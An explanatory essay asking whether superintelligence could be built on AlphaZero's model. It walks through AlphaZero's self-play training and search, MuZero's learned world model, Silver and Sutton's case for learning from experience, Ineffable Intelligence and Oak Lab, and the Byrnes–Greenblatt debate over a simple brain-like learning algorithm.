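# Could people build a real-world superintelligence the way AlphaZero was built?

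## How AlphaZero was built and what people supplied

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It started with random moves and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing millions of games against itself. DeepMind (2018) announced that it had beaten a world-champion program in each game. The programmers wrote a procedure for learning, without specifying how to play well, and ran it on several thousand chips to produce a player that none of them could have beaten.

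A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best people, and large organisations of them, at nearly all cognitive work, from proving theorems to running a company. If AlphaZero is a fair model, the people who build one won't need to be superhuman at that work themselves, but they will need to understand learning well enough to design a training process that produces the skill.

A learning algorithm is a procedure that people write to turn data or experience into skill. It produces a learned system, whose skills nobody writes by hand. AlphaZero's learning algorithm fits into a few pages of code, and it produced a learned system made of a large set of numbers that no programmer could have written.

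On the direct route to superintelligence, people design the training process that produces it. They may use AI tools such as coding assistants, which write, run and correct software and may work alone for hours. On the indirect route, people build AI systems that design this training process. People usually picture this route as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI development, which yields better systems that improve it further. A researcher who has an idea for a new learning algorithm and lets an assistant program it is still on the direct route, but one who asks an AI for a better algorithm and runs whatever comes back is not. Many real cases will fall in between, and which route they belong to depends on who had the ideas that mattered.

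AlphaZero is a clear example of the direct route. People thought of every part of its training process, so we can list what they had to provide.

### Copying people and learning by trial

AlphaZero and today's language models are both neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's outputs do better on some measure, and the main kinds of training differ in which measure they use.

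Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people wrote or did. For Go, a programmer takes a position from a game between strong players, compares the network's suggested move with the move the human made, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its suggestion closer to the human's. The adjustment doesn't depend on whether the move helps win the game. Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, applies the same principle at a much larger scale, training the network to predict the next piece of text in enormous amounts of mostly human writing.

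Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good behaviour. The system acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator, a piece of software or a part of the world, and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for how well things went. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In Go, the reward can be just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program can check, as it can check whether software passes a test or whether a proof is valid. But a single +1 at the end of a two-hundred-move game gives very little information about which moves deserved the credit. Much of AlphaZero's design addresses this problem.

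Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system's opponents or problems come from copies of itself. The opponents stay at a useful level because they improve as the system does, and only the computing budget limits the number of games.

### How the program picks a move

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gave the full account of AlphaZero in *Science* in December 2018. It describes a single neural network that takes in the board position and outputs p, a list with a probability for each move, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Together, p and v are roughly like a strong player's first impression of which moves look natural and who stands better.

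The program then checks that glance by looking ahead, with a method named Monte Carlo tree search. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows one line of moves into the future. At every position along the line, the program takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, and P is the probability that the network gave the move at first sight. N counts visits to the position, and n counts visits to the move. The constant c sets how much weight goes to exploring. (In the full version c grows slowly with N, but with the constants that AlphaZero used it starts at 1.25 and has only reached about 1.29 after 800 simulations.)

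The first term favours moves that have led to good results so far. The second favours moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries others. The search therefore eventually tries even moves that the network rated poorly, and a highly rated move loses its advantage if it leads to bad positions.

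When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The program stores p for later visits and includes v in the average Q of every move on the line, switching the sign of v at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the line reaches the end of a game, the program uses the true result, determined by the rules, instead of the network's estimate.

A small search with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In this example, c is 1, every Q starts at 0, and the network's first evaluation of the position counts as the position's first visit. Move A looks natural but leads to trouble.

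| Simulation | N | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | +0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.22 | B | +0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.24 | B | +0.3 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.26 | A | −0.4 |
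| 8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.28 | B | +0.4 |

In the second row, A has one visit and an average of −0.2, so its score is −0.2 + 0.6 × √2 / 2, or 0.22. B has no visits, so its score is 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1, or 0.42, and the search tries B next. By the seventh simulation, A's score has risen enough for the search to try it again, and the result is even worse than the first. After eight simulations, the search has visited A twice, B six times and C never, giving them visit shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The search has reversed the network's initial two-to-one preference for A over B.

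In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. In chess matches, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as its opponent Stockfish. Such a small search works because the network's move probabilities, p, steer nearly all of the simulations toward a few plausible moves.

### How the games improve the network

The visit shares from the search, which the papers write as π, usually favor better moves than the probabilities p that the search began with. The central trick is that the program generates its own training targets: it trains the network to output immediately what the network and 800 simulations worked out slowly. The next search then starts from the improved network's estimates and reaches still better conclusions, which become the next targets.

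Something has to keep this loop honest, because a network that learned only from its own opinions could drift anywhere. The final result of each game does that. When a self-play game ends, the program scores it by the rules as z, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and attaches that result to every position in the game from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

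(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

The first term is the squared error of the network's forecast. The second is large when the network gives low probability to moves the search favoured. The penalty makes the network less likely to memorise particular positions.

Suppose the network in the example had rated the position at v = 0.1 and the player went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second is −(0.25 × log 0.6 + 0.75 × log 0.3), about 1.03. If training made p match the search's shares exactly, the second term would fall to 0.56, its minimum for this position. One position changes the weights only slightly. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions in each.

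The loop could also get stuck on moves the network favored early on, so the designers added some randomness. The computer-chess forum thread *Alphazero news* reproduces settings from DeepMind's published pseudocode. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random in proportion to the visit counts. At the start of every search, it also mixes noise into the network's move probabilities, giving the noise a quarter of the weight, so that every legal move has some chance of being explored.

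According to the 2018 paper, 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips for running neural networks) played the games, and 16 second-generation TPUs trained the network on them. That is about 300 chips generating experience for each one used for training, though the ratio is loose because the two generations of chip differ. This arrangement makes sense only where chips can generate the experience the system learns from.

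### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero

The recipe did not arrive in this form. DeepMind reached it over about three years, mostly by taking things out.

AlphaGo, the first version, relied heavily on people. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that its training began with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. A network learned to predict the human player's move and got 57% right, compared with 44% for the best earlier attempt. This took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, the graphics chips most researchers use to train neural networks. The network then spent a day on reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself, and the result beat the version trained only on human games more than 80% of the time. A second network trained for another week to predict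 the winner, using 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

The designers also supplied Go knowledge by hand. The networks' input included the outcome of "ladders", a standard capturing sequence, and a fast, crude move-picker with about 110,000 small patterns of stones played games out to the end to help judge positions. In October 2015 AlphaGo, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Inside the finished program, the network that copied people worked better than the stronger one that had practised by self-play, which at the time made human games look hard to do without. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning homes in on a single best one.

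In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced the next version, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It used no human games or handmade features, and it did not judge positions by playing games out to the end. It had the single network and training loop described above, with 1,600 simulations per move. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After three days it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games.

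It is unclear how much of the gain came from leaving out human input. As a control, the developers trained a network of the same design only to copy human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught player did, at 54% against 49%, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of training. This is good evidence that predicting expert moves and winning games are different skills, but it doesn't show that human games are useless as a starting point, because the control never went on to self-play. The closest thing to such a test is the match between AlphaGo Zero's longer run and AlphaGo Master, a program with the same algorithm and network design that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11, but Master also used the older handmade features and playouts, so the result can't be attributed to the human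 games alone.

AlphaZero's designers removed the remaining features that suited only Go. A Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry, so AlphaZero did not use it. The designers also allowed for draws, whereas AlphaGo Zero had treated every game as having a winner. They had tuned AlphaGo Zero's settings for Go, but they used the same AlphaZero settings for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for shrinking the weight changes.

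| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | 21 million in a shorter, 34-hour run | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

The times and results come from the 2018 paper, and the game counts come from a preprint published a year earlier, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The preprint reported a separate chess match, played at a fixed one minute per move. According to the news site ChessBase, the conditions under which Stockfish had to play that match caused an outcry. In the 2018 match, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in its own championship.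 AlphaZero still won, and it won again with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong. Only the learning algorithm was general, and it was general across three board games. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and the one that mastered chess could not have played a legal game of shogi. A superintelligence would need a single learned system with many different skills. AlphaZero is evidence that one procedure can find very different skills, but it provides no evidence on whether one network can hold them all.

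### MuZero learns the rules it searches with

Every simulation in AlphaZero's search depends on knowing exactly what each move does. The rules of chess specify this, but no set of rules does so for a factory, a hospital or a negotiation. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues tried to remove the requirement in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019).

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, rule out illegal moves, and recognise when a game was over. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, does all three with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the consequences of actions. One part of the network turns what the program observes into an internal state, a list of numbers. A second part takes a state and an imagined action and gives the next state, along with any immediate reward. A third gives p and v for a state,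 as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on these internal states.

Training compares the model's predictions for five simulated steps with the search's recommended moves, the outcome and the rewards from the next five steps of real play. The model's internal state needs to contain only what helps predict those three quantities, which is much less to learn than a faithful representation of the world. It doesn't have to look like a chessboard or contain enough information to redraw one.

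MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. The same method also learned to play 57 Atari video games from the picture on the screen, and did better than the previous best program in 42 of them. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate there. MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, two games that rarely award points, while the human testers averaged 4,753 and 6,464 respectively.

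MuZero shows that a system can learn a simulator good enough to plan with, but the program still practised on an exact copy of the real game, which could run at any speed and supply any number of games. For each board game, 1,000 TPUs were used for playing and 16 for learning. For each Atari game, the program took in 20 billion frames, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. The program also received a list of the legal moves for the actual position on the board, and the game itself always supplied the score.

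DeepMind has since used both programs outside games. Its overview, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, reports that versions of AlphaZero have found faster algorithms for sorting, hashing and multiplying matrices, and that MuZero helps to compress YouTube videos. It describes robotics and other messy settings, where nobody knows the rules, as challenges still to come. The successes resemble games in the most important respect, because a computer can test an attempt automatically and quickly try again. With sorting, for example, it can check whether the list came out in order and time how long that took.

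### Which parts came from people

"Without human knowledge" is a fair description of AlphaZero if "knowledge" means knowing how to play well. The 2017 preprint gives a short list of all the knowledge about the games that people supplied. The program had the complete rules. The designers arranged the network's inputs and outputs as grids to match the board, and used the rules to encode castling, repeated positions, promotion and the like. They set the exploration noise according to the typical number of legal moves and cut off games that went on too long.

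People also had to choose a scoring rule that a program could apply, even though winning at Go is about as clear a goal as exists. Under the rules people normally use, a game has no well-defined result if play stops before the borders between territories are settled. Human players settle them or agree on who owns what, but a program that starts with random moves leaves messy positions. The designers therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final position.

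The preprint's list leaves out general-purpose parts, such as the search and the network design, because they are not knowledge about chess or Go. People supplied those too, and much of the playing strength depends on them. With search, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Its network alone, playing whatever move had the highest p, rated 3,055, slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues also compared network designs by training them on the same games. A newer type of layer, from image-recognition research, added more than 600 points, and merging the original AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. Self-play could not have produced either change, because the learning algorithm could adjust the network's weights but could not redesign the network or the search.

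The learning algorithm discovered the strategy and tactics that a Go or chess teacher would teach. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner sequences that professionals use and later favored variations nobody had known. It learned ladders late in training, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns. AlphaZero also discovered the popular human chess openings on its own.

Training a superintelligence the way AlphaZero was trained would require an equivalent of each item in the first five rows below, covering nearly all cognitive work, not just board games.

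| Part of the system | In AlphaZero | In MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: what moves are legal, what they do, when the game ends | People supplied them | People supplied them for real play; the search uses learned substitutes |
| An exact score for a finished game | People supplied it | People supplied it |
| A perfect simulator to search with | People supplied it | Learned model instead |
| Search method and its constants | People supplied them | People supplied them |
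| Network design, input format and training settings | People supplied them | People supplied them |
| Which moves deserve attention (p) | Learned | Learned |
| Who stands better (v) | Learned | Learned |
| Openings, tactics and strategy | Learned | Learned |

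## The case for learning from experience without human data

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks the same kind of learning can produce superintelligence. People would still write the learning algorithm and the system would still learn by trial and error, but it would practise on much more than board games. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by Silver and his former teacher Richard Sutton, gives the fullest statement of this view. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

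The essay argues that no system will get far beyond people unless it learns from the results of its own actions. Silver has since founded a company on the bolder idea that a system can do without human data altogether. The first claim does not establish the second, because a system could learn from human data first and then from its own actions.

### Why human data might set a ceiling

Silver and Sutton grant that imitation has achieved a lot. One language model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents because people have left examples of all three. But Silver and Sutton doubt that imitation alone can produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. One reason they give is that, by 2025, AI companies had used up, or would soon use up, most of the writing that could still improve a strong model, and progress from imitation alone was slowing. Another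 is that existing writing doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved yet.

Silver and Sutton's most interesting argument is about people judging a model's answers. After pretraining, companies usually train a language model further on human ratings, where an expert decides whether an answer is good or picks the best of several. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" because the expert decides before anyone has acted on the answer and seen what happens.

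Suppose an AI proposes two treatments for an illness. An expert expects treatment A to help 70 patients in 100 and treatment B to help 40. In fact, A would help 60 and B would help 80. Training pushes the system toward A if the reward is the expert's rating, and toward B if the reward is the number of patients who recover. When the reward is the expert's rating, extra computing power only makes the system better at proposing treatments the expert rates highly. It can't learn that the expert undervalues B, because nothing in its training depends on whether B works.

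On this view, people can still supply the reward, as long as they report the consequences of the system's actions. In Silver and Sutton's example, someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty gives the system information about the world, while an expert who only reads the recipe gives it an opinion.

The argument that human judgment limits what a system can learn is sound, but it applies less widely than it seems to. People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. A mathematician may be able to check a proof she would never have found, so her ratings can train a system to do things she can't. The system is limited by what the judge can recognise, which may be well above what the judge can do. This limit is a serious obstacle where quality shows only after somebody has tried the idea, as with a new drug or a business plan.

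In an interview for WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver imagined releasing a language model in a society that believed the Earth was flat. The model would learn the belief from what people wrote. Without a way to interact with the world, Silver said, it would stay a flat-earther even if it kept improving its own code. Better code would not give it observations that nobody had made. This is an objection to the indirect route, in which language models take over AI research and build their own successors, as most of the large AI companies hope they will.

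Silver and Sutton give a historical version of the same example in their 2025 essay. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People changed how they reasoned by testing hypotheses, and Silver and Sutton think an AI will have to do the same.

Silver's flat-Earth example works only because the model in it can't observe the world. If the same model had a few years of observations of ships, stars and lunar eclipses, it might well find the mistake, perhaps sooner because it had read some geometry. The people who worked out that the Earth is round had also learned from teachers. So the example is a good argument for observation and experiment, but not against starting from human writing.

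Sutton made a related argument in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He said that generative AI is good at imitation but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. He wants agents that produce variations, evaluate them and select the best on their own, which AlphaZero did with moves in a game.

A language model that only imitates has no such test of its ideas, but engineers can give it one, such as a program that checks proofs. By late 2026, systems built on language models were solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* mentions OpenAI's GPT-6 and the Millennium Prize problems. It is therefore no longer plausible that a system that starts from human text can't discover anything. Silver and Sutton originally claimed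 only that imitation "in isolation" would fall short, which is compatible with these results because the companies that build the models also train them by reinforcement learning.

### The Bitter Lesson

The position goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that AI methods with human knowledge built in eventually lose to general methods that improve with more computing power. As The Algorithmic Bridge explains, a programmer who writes in knowledge of good chess moves may win in the short term, but letting the machine search and learn works better in the long run. Sutton drew his examples from chess, Go and image recognition. DeepMind's path from AlphaGo to AlphaZero fits the pattern well, since the programs got stronger as the designers removed the human games and the handmade Go features.

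People who accept the lesson disagree about whether large language models follow it. The Algorithmic Bridge counts all of them as examples, because they improved mainly through more data, more computing power and larger networks. But according to *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026), Sutton thinks language models have not really followed the lesson, because they depend on a fixed stock of human data and stop learning after release.

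The central question is whether human writing counts as built-in knowledge. Programmers don't choose which facts about chess or chemistry a language model learns, so pretraining looks like the kind of general method that Sutton recommended. But more chips don't produce more human writing, whereas they did produce more games for AlphaZero. Sutton has a fair point about which methods win in the long run, but that is a poor guide to which one will reach superintelligence first.

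The lesson also causes a problem for the direct route. If handmade chess knowledge loses to learned chess knowledge, handmade learning algorithms might also lose to learned ones. The Algorithmic Bridge draws this conclusion and makes no exception for AI research. AlphaZero's network design and search were handmade.

### Four changes to how AI systems learn

Silver and Sutton propose to change the length of an AI's experience, the actions it can take, the source of its reward and the way it plans. AlphaZero already had simple versions of most of these.

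| | Language models, as Silver and Sutton saw them in 2025 | AlphaZero | Their proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Short conversations, with little or nothing carried over | Separate games | One stream that lasts for months or years |
| Actions | Mostly writing text to a user | Legal moves | Running code, using computers, operating instruments |
| Reward | Mostly an expert's opinion of the answer | The result of the game | Measured consequences in the world |
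| Planning | Reasoning in human language | Search with the exact rules | Search with a learned world model |

A long stream of experience lets a system adapt to one person or one problem. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant that tracks someone's sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjusts its advice based on what helps. A long stream of experience also lets a system pursue goals whose early steps may be useless or even harmful on their own.

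This makes it much harder to work out which actions deserve the credit. AlphaZero could wait for the end of each game, but a system with a ten-year goal can't learn that way. One of the older ideas that Silver and Sutton want to revive is temporal difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988. The system keeps a forecast V of the total reward still to come, and corrects each forecast with the help of the next one. In its simplest form, the rule is

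new V(now) = V(now) + α · [r + V(next) − V(now)]

Here r is the reward received between the two forecasts, and α is a small number that sets how far each correction goes. Suppose a language tutor forecasts that a student will gain 60 more points on Spanish tests over the coming years. After a month the student has gained 10 points, and the tutor now forecasts another 55. Together these make 65, so the old forecast was apparently 5 points too low. With α at 0.1, the tutor raises its forecast for students in the original situation from 60 to 60.5, without waiting for the last exam.

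The weakness is that the correction relies on the later forecast, which may be wrong too. The method worked well enough to produce superhuman backgammon, but backgammon games are short. Silver and Sutton say the field will need new ways to estimate value from long, unfinished streams of experience. They also want systems to plan in larger units, so that "go to the gym" can be a single step instead of thousands of small movements.

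They expect AI systems to act by using computers, both through the screens that people use and by running code directly. A system could operate a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm in the same way. When they wrote, prototypes could already use an ordinary computer screen.

An agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. An AI tutor's reward might depend on its students' exam results, and an AI materials scientist's on the measured strength of a new material. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users guide which measurements count. They also cite an earlier hypothesis that pursuing even one reward in a rich enough world could produce broad intelligence.

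For planning, they want a world model like the one MuZero learned for games. A health assistant could use one to predict how recommending a gym or a health podcast would affect a person's heart rate and sleep, then choose between them. It would then correct the model based on what actually happened. They also think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and expect that a system that learns how to think from experience could find more efficient ones.

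### From games to the world

Reinforcement learning had many successes before language models became dominant. Silver and Sutton list poker, the video games StarCraft II and Gran Turismo, a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, and the cooling of data centres. Nearly all of this took place in simulators with a clear score. They admit that these systems "did not leap the gap" to reality, where problems are open-ended and have many possible rewards, most of which seem badly defined. Human data contains examples of a huge variety of tasks, which offered a way around this difficulty, and researchers largely dropped learning from experience in favour of it. Silver and Sutton think the field gained breadth but lost the ability of systems like AlphaZero to discover things for themselves.

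They thought the gap could now be crossed because AI agents had begun to act in complicated real settings, such as ordinary computers, and reinforcement learning had begun to work on open-ended reasoning, especially in mathematics.

Both developments depended on human data. The agents that could use computers were language models. DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof was trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs made by people before it generated a hundred million more, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, the essay's other mathematical example, was built on a pretrained language model. These examples are decent evidence that a system can use experience to improve beyond the human data it started with, but hardly evidence that it could get that far with no human data at all.

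Silver and Sutton's essay allows a system to use some human data. They wrote that learning from experience would combine AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the breadth of language models, and that a small amount of human data might support a large amount of independent learning. A company that pretrains a language model and then lets it learn from the consequences of its actions for years would be following most of their advice.

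They were also optimistic that the technology of 2025, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. Sutton sounded less satisfied in July 2026, when he and his former student Khurram Javed announced a company named Oak Lab. The Decoder quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". If he is right, money and chips won't be enough for the direct route, and people will also have to come up with those ideas.

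### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver is trying the version without human data. In January 2026, after leaving DeepMind, he became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The company says it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic movement, in a statement Google Cloud (2026) published when announcing a computing deal. The company expects this system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then go beyond them. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, has described the plan as having no pretraining (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*).

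AlphaZero rediscovered human chess openings because the rules of chess make some openings better than others for anyone who plays. A system learning without human data would need a comparable reason to invent language, presumably other agents with whom it gains something by communicating. Even then, it might invent a language that no person understands, and people would still need a way to ask it for things.

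Silver told WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided "an amazing shortcut", while systems that learn for themselves run on a renewable fuel and can keep learning without limit. The comparison is good, but it doesn't favour starting without human data, since countries built their first wind turbines and solar panels with energy from coal and oil. A stronger reason to leave out human data would be that it instils bad habits of thought that later experience can't undo. Silver and Sutton worry about inherited errors, but their essay's remedy is to test inherited assumptions against reality.

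There is also a practical reason for a separate company. Silver said he wanted one elite laboratory to work on this approach "a hundred percent", not as a small part of an organisation devoted to language models. Even someone who thinks the approach will probably fail could agree that somebody should try it properly.

Ineffable Intelligence will at least have the money to try. WIRED reported in April 2026 that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, calls this Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first major round of investment).

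Much of the effort so far has gone into computing. In May the company began working with the chipmaker NVIDIA on systems designed for reinforcement learning. Pretraining sends a fixed collection of data through the chips, but a system that learns from experience has to act, observe the result, score it and update itself in a tight loop, which puts a different load on memory and on the connections between chips. AlphaZero also needed this loop, on a smaller scale. In June the company chose Google Cloud as its preferred provider and planned one of the largest clusters of Google's A5X machines, which use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. The two companies didn't announce how many chips the cluster would have.

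Much of the experience will apparently come from simulations. NVIDIA describes the joint work as preparation for models that learn "through simulation and experience", and Fast AI Jobs lists a post at the company titled *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. Little public detail is available about what these universes would contain.

Simulation solves the problem of speed but brings back the flat-Earth problem. If the people who write a simulator believe that the Earth is flat, they will simulate a flat Earth, and no amount of practice there will teach a system otherwise. This objection doesn't apply to mathematics, where a proof checker contains all the rules that matter, but it does apply to biology and economics, where nobody knows the rules well enough to write them all down. Silver's best reply would be that a system can learn in simulation how to investigate an unfamiliar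 world, and then investigate ours. That is possible, but the system would still need real experience to find out where the simulator was wrong.

Sutton seems to no longer agree with Silver on this point. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed defend what they call the "big world hypothesis": the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it. They call synthetic data (training data generated by a computer) "a big mistake". Oak Lab is therefore working on agents that learn while they operate. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones, but Sutton considers it "totally curable". The lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the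 power a human brain uses.

In September 2026 Kahn reported that Ineffable Intelligence had six new "cofounders", four of them from DeepMind. Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee the science team, worked on groups of AI agents that learn to compete and cooperate, including AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player. Such work could matter a great deal to the company's plan, because other learning agents can make a simulated world harder and more varied than its programmers made it, much as self-play did for AlphaZero.

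The company had apparently published no technical results by early December 2026. That isn't surprising for a laboratory about a year old, but it means the funding and hires show only that well-informed people think the idea is worth a large bet.

Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable Intelligence, may be the hire that reveals the most about the company's choice between the direct and indirect routes. In 2025 Oh was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes the appointment as a hint that the company will automate some of its own research. If AI discovers the learning algorithm that finally works, even the company most committed to AlphaZero's example will have reached superintelligence partly by the indirect route.

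## The case for a simple learning algorithm that a small team could find

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks that a small team could reach superintelligence with little more than a gaming computer. The team would first have to discover a much better learning algorithm, one that works roughly as the human brain does. Byrnes calls this scenario "brain in a box in a basement", and it is the purest form of the direct route. Ineffable Intelligence, by contrast, has over a billion dollars and plans to use one of the largest clusters of its kind. Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, hopes that nobody finds the algorithm soon.

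Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responded in a comment under the essay, and Byrnes replied. Greenblatt accepts that a new kind of AI may overtake language models, but he doubts that it would happen suddenly or that a small team would build it.

### What the brain shows

Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as about 100 million copies of one small unit, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the cortex starts out more or less random and uses a single procedure to learn to see, speak and do physics.

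Byrnes has another argument for readers who doubt this picture of the cortex. Genes build the whole brain, and the human genome is rather small, so the brain's design can't be very complicated. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees either. Yet with the same brain design, people invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. A person can also take up industrial design, or learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control, without a new kind of brain. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He calls a machine that has it brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence).

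The brain proves that some algorithm can do this, but people may still be unable to find it. Byrnes points out that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the six layers, and that none has led to a simulation that does anything impressive. He takes this as a sign that an important idea is still missing, but it also means that neuroscientists haven't found it in decades of well-funded work.

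Farming and rockets are also slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because no single brain invented them. Millions of people did, over thousands of years, each starting from what others had taught them. One brain's learning produces a capable adult, but a machine would need to learn much more than that to go far beyond what people already know. Byrnes would answer that a machine can learn that much by running faster than a brain, copying itself and pooling what the copies learn.

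Greenblatt objects to the word "simple". He thinks the brain is far more complicated than a language model, and that even simple ideas can take a long time to work out. He says thirty pages would be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took many years of research. Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on some twenty separate discoveries, which the genome could easily encode but which might each be hard to make.

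A more radical objection is that people have already found the core algorithm. One commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several rivals to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, perform about as well as it does. If one design is about as good as another, most further gains will come from more data and chips, and a small team has nothing left to discover.

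### How much computing it would take

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a system to human level from scratch. He puts this at a thousandth of the computing companies were using to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10²². A commenter on the essay estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, fifteen times as many. That much computing cost about $200,000 at the time. By either estimate, thousands of groups around the world could afford to try.

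Byrnes bases the guess on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, which he defends elsewhere. In this essay he argues only that experience with language models is a poor guide, because different learning algorithms get very different results from the same amount of computing. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

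Greenblatt thinks the first working version would be inefficient. To match top experts, it might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, and researchers would then spend years making it more efficient. Somebody with a large cluster would have trained a system that could do much of the work of AI research well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. In that case, the big companies would reach superintelligence before a small team did, and AI systems would do much of the remaining design work.

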